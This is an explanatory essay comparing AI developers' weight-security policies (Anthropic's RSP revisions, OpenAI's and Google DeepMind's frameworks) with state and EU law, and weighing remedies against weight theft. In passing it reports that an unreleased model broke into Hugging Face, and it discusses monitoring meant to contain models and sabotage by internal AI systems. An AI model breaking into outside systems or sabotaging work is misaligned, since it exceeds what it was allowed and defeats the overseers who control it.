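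ASL-3 security was supposed to make non-state attackers unlikely to steal model weights and states unable to steal them "without significant expense". That is a lower standard than RAND's SL4, but it did cover states, and Anthropic promised to meet it before training an ASL-3 model. Today's agents can work for days without help, so they would probably have triggered the 2023 rule. But the promise was voluntary, and Anthropic could rewrite it.

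### How the link weakened

The first big change came in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), autonomy became a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing and faster preparation but no longer required ASL-3. Anthropic had decided that the early forms of autonomy it first worried about didn't justify such strict protection. It also added a separate threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

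The same update let post-training improvements build up for six months between full assessments, instead of three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a reasonable complaint, but agent training is a kind of post-training, so a model could now become a much better agent between full assessments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security. But the update excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give large numbers of people dangerous biological help. For AI research, it was mainly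 worried about sabotage by AI systems inside the company.

Those reasons fit the dangers the policy listed, but a state might want an agent for hacking, which was never one of the policy's formal categories. The 2025 policy mentioned cyber operations only as something Anthropic was assessing, and the 2026 version dropped the mention. So an agent could be very good at hacking without triggering any extra security under the policy, although hacking was Anthropic's main reason for not making Mythos Preview generally available.

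Anthropic activated ASL-3 that same month, when it launched Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company hadn't yet determined whether the model needed it. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, just above the 5% minimum it had expected to need. The protections weren't designed to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, because the company expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't help them do much more harm. Even if that was true of Opus 4, it is much harder to believe of an agent that finds zero-days on its own.

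### What became a recommendation in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 is now in the second group. The policy recommends it, roughly, for models that could help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research. It says developers of such models should be able to argue convincingly that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

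Anthropic's own plan is more modest. For models that could help make weapons, the company will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate research, it will fund ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search those logs for threats. It doesn't promise to reach SL4 before training either kind of model.

The reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible".

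RAND's finding, which dates from 2024, supports only part of this argument. It suggests that no company can stop top-priority state operations alone, which is what SL5 requires. Anthropic recommends SL4, which requires stopping routine state operations, and the finding doesn't suggest that a company can't do that alone.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, makes a better argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the old policy's higher thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to protect the weights from states in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or limiting deployment so severely that it would have a similar effect.

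### When the strictest recommendation applies

Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps the SL4 recommendation but changes the test for automated research. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Now the threshold applies in either of two cases:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
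- AI progress reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, double its normal rate, probably in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective in a year (9 × 9), not 18 times.

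The ability to replace a whole research department is a very high threshold for a rule about theft, because a state could want to steal an agent that is far less capable. Anthropic itself says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding measures.

In the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development, which could include training, but only under conditions that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model past this threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors at that level can make such a case and Anthropic can't yet match them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay.

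These promises could matter, but Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. Companies keep their best models and their security secret, so "clear evidence" about a competitor's next model will be rare. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but that is a weaker commitment than its 2023 promise.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

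Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog analysis from the research group GovAI, were at first negative about the new policy. They worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also note that Anthropic now starts from a low level of protection and raises it only if others do or if it has a clear lead, whereas the old policy started high and allowed exceptions.

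They became more positive after looking more closely. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and from 2024 a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also like the new public risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

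Karnofsky replies that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced a very costly pause, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want it to keep facing that pressure.

This is a serious problem for any rule that lets a company decide whether its own model is dangerous. It is also a reason to give that decision to an outside assessor with no stake in the next launch, who could apply a strict rule without the same temptation.

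Karnofsky also doubts that protecting weights should always come first. The old policy led to a concerted push on security, especially on bandwidth limits, but he worries that it drew effort away from dull improvements that protect against many threats at once. This is a fair point about a security team's priorities, but it doesn't settle whether a company should train a more powerful agent while both kinds of work are unfinished.

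### OpenAI's two thresholds

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do so during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The Critical rule suits the problem of theft better because it can apply before anyone outside the company uses the model.

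OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls for OpenAI to say which attackers it plans to stop and which it doesn't. It also calls for evidence from outside tests and a plan for having the option of SL5. Without a named attacker, "sufficiently" could mean protection against a gang or against an intelligence agency.

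The Critical rule was first seriously tested in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face and another, Astra, appeared to approach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. This is probably the clearest example of a developer delaying agent training because its safeguards weren't ready.

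OpenAI's new requirements apply well before release. For models at or above the level of one called Sol, the company requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. If staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. Monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20%.

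But OpenAI designed most of these measures to contain the model rather than to prevent theft. Some do help with both, since isolated networks and fewer standing privileges make escape and theft harder. In its post, OpenAI doesn't name a RAND level or say that the weights must be safe from theft by states before training resumes. It says it will extend the framework to join safeguards "across training and deployment", which would help against theft only if those safeguards strongly protect the weights.

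### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links model abilities to RAND's security levels (SLs) most directly. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers.

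The company's reason is that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards, both those trained into the model and those added around it. Deployment limits fail after a theft for the same reason. But SL2 looks low for cyberattacks on that reasoning, because the agencies that would most like to steal a hacking agent are far more capable than the attackers SL2 is meant to stop.

These levels are recommendations for the whole field, and Google DeepMind notes that their value depends on other developers adopting them. They are also based on what a model can do, so they don't ensure that SL4 is ready before the company trains a model that needs it.

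### What the laws require

Voluntary policies are now common. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some of these practices into law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, but the law lets the developer decide how strong that security should be. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

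SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a government copied an agent and used it quietly for espionage, the developer might never have to report the theft under this law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. Under the version the legislature first passed in 2025, a theft of weights could count as a reportable incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Later amendments brought the text much closer to California's but kept New York's shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

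The EU goes further on security and reporting. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which extends this protection over the model's whole life, until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. Under the code, companies choose which attackers they aim to stop, but must at least consider outside non-state attackers and insiders. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

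The Act is less clear about models used only inside a company. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but its introductory text says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. A company that trains an agent purely to do its own AI research could try to rely on the exemption.

Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the California and EU rules, and Anthropic has a similar document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the law. So a company might be able to weaken its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

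| Rule | When security must be in place | How strong it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Before training a model that needs ASL-3 | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed, states only at significant expense |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Before further development only in certain situations involving competitors | ASL-3 or better for weapons risks; SL4 is a recommendation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Before deployment at High, during development at Critical | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
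| Google DeepMind, 2025 | When a model reaches a dangerous ability | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations |
| California's SB 53 | Before release, since it covers unreleased weights | Whatever the developer's published framework says |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and code | Throughout the model's life, with a disputed exemption for research | "Adequate" against attackers the company names |

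### Proposals for a mandatory standard

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed stricter rules, mainly for the US federal government to adopt. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would need a security programme covering the whole development environment, including training systems and weights. They would have to test their defences regularly and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them.

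The proposal would also close California's reporting gap, because any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights would count as a critical incident. The developer would have to report the removal within 15 days of discovering it or having good reason to suspect it. Outside evaluators with access to models without safeguards would also need strong security, which is sensible because a thief could otherwise steal from the evaluator.

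But the proposal doesn't set a minimum security level. It says security should be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which leaves a lot to interpretation. Its strongest penalties also concern deployment. A government agency could seek fines for deploying unsafe models, block new releases or restrict existing ones. Blocking a release wouldn't stop a company from training an agent in a poorly protected data centre.

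A mandatory standard could instead apply when a developer plans a training run. Nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do at that stage, but the developer knows roughly how much computing it will use and whether it will get agent training. A regulator could require an inspection before that training starts. This would cover some harmless models, so the rule might exempt any that are weaker than an agent already available for download. The EU code has a similar exemption from its security measures.

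### Which remedies are worth the cost?

Making security a condition of training is the most direct remedy, but developers could also keep fewer copies of the model's weights, postpone agent training or get more help from governments.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-proof security before training | Possibly years of delay | Most state theft, if the security works | Distillation, and developers outside the rule |
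| Fewer copies and locations | Less computing capacity for each model | Theft from neglected copies and weak sites | A strong attack on a remaining site |
| Delayed agent training | A less useful model in the meantime | Theft of a finished agent | A state that can add the training itself |
| State assistance | Public money and more government influence | Some spies and secret methods of attack | Everyday carelessness inside the company |

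Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the cheapest first step. Deleting old copies from researchers' machines costs almost nothing. Cutting the number of sites that hold copies costs more but may reduce the risk a lot. If each site has a 2% chance of a breach each year, going from 20 sites to four lowers the yearly chance of at least one breach from about 33% to 8%. Attackers would probably concentrate on the remaining four, but even if that doubled the risk at each, the total would be about 15%.

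Delaying agent training helps more if the developer uses the time to prepare a secure facility for it. Suppose pre-training takes 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and agent training takes another million chip-days. A secure facility with 10,000 chips could do the agent training in 100 days. The developer could do the pre-training in an ordinary data centre, where a thief might still steal the pre-trained weights but not the finished agent.

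Training agents in a small secure facility would be much cheaper than securing everything. But if agent training took as much computing as pre-training, it would take 900 days there. The finished weights would also have to leave the facility if the company wanted to sell access to millions of people. So the arrangement suits an agent for internal research or a small group of partners better than a public product.

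Governments would help most by vetting staff and warning of secret attack methods. Anthropic also proposes trying out security tests run by or with government agencies. A government that pays for the building and vets the staff would gain influence over the agent, and perhaps access to it, which may concern people who worry about powerful states.

Allowing agents to be trained only under strict security would offer the best protection, but it requires facilities that are secure enough. If a government imposed this condition now, it would be close to a ban on frontier agents for several years, which is what some supporters want. If a ban is not the goal, it would make sense to build secure facilities first and set a date after which the most dangerous agent training can happen only there. Companies would then know that they would lose training time if they delayed improving their security,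 and that their competitors faced the same deadline.
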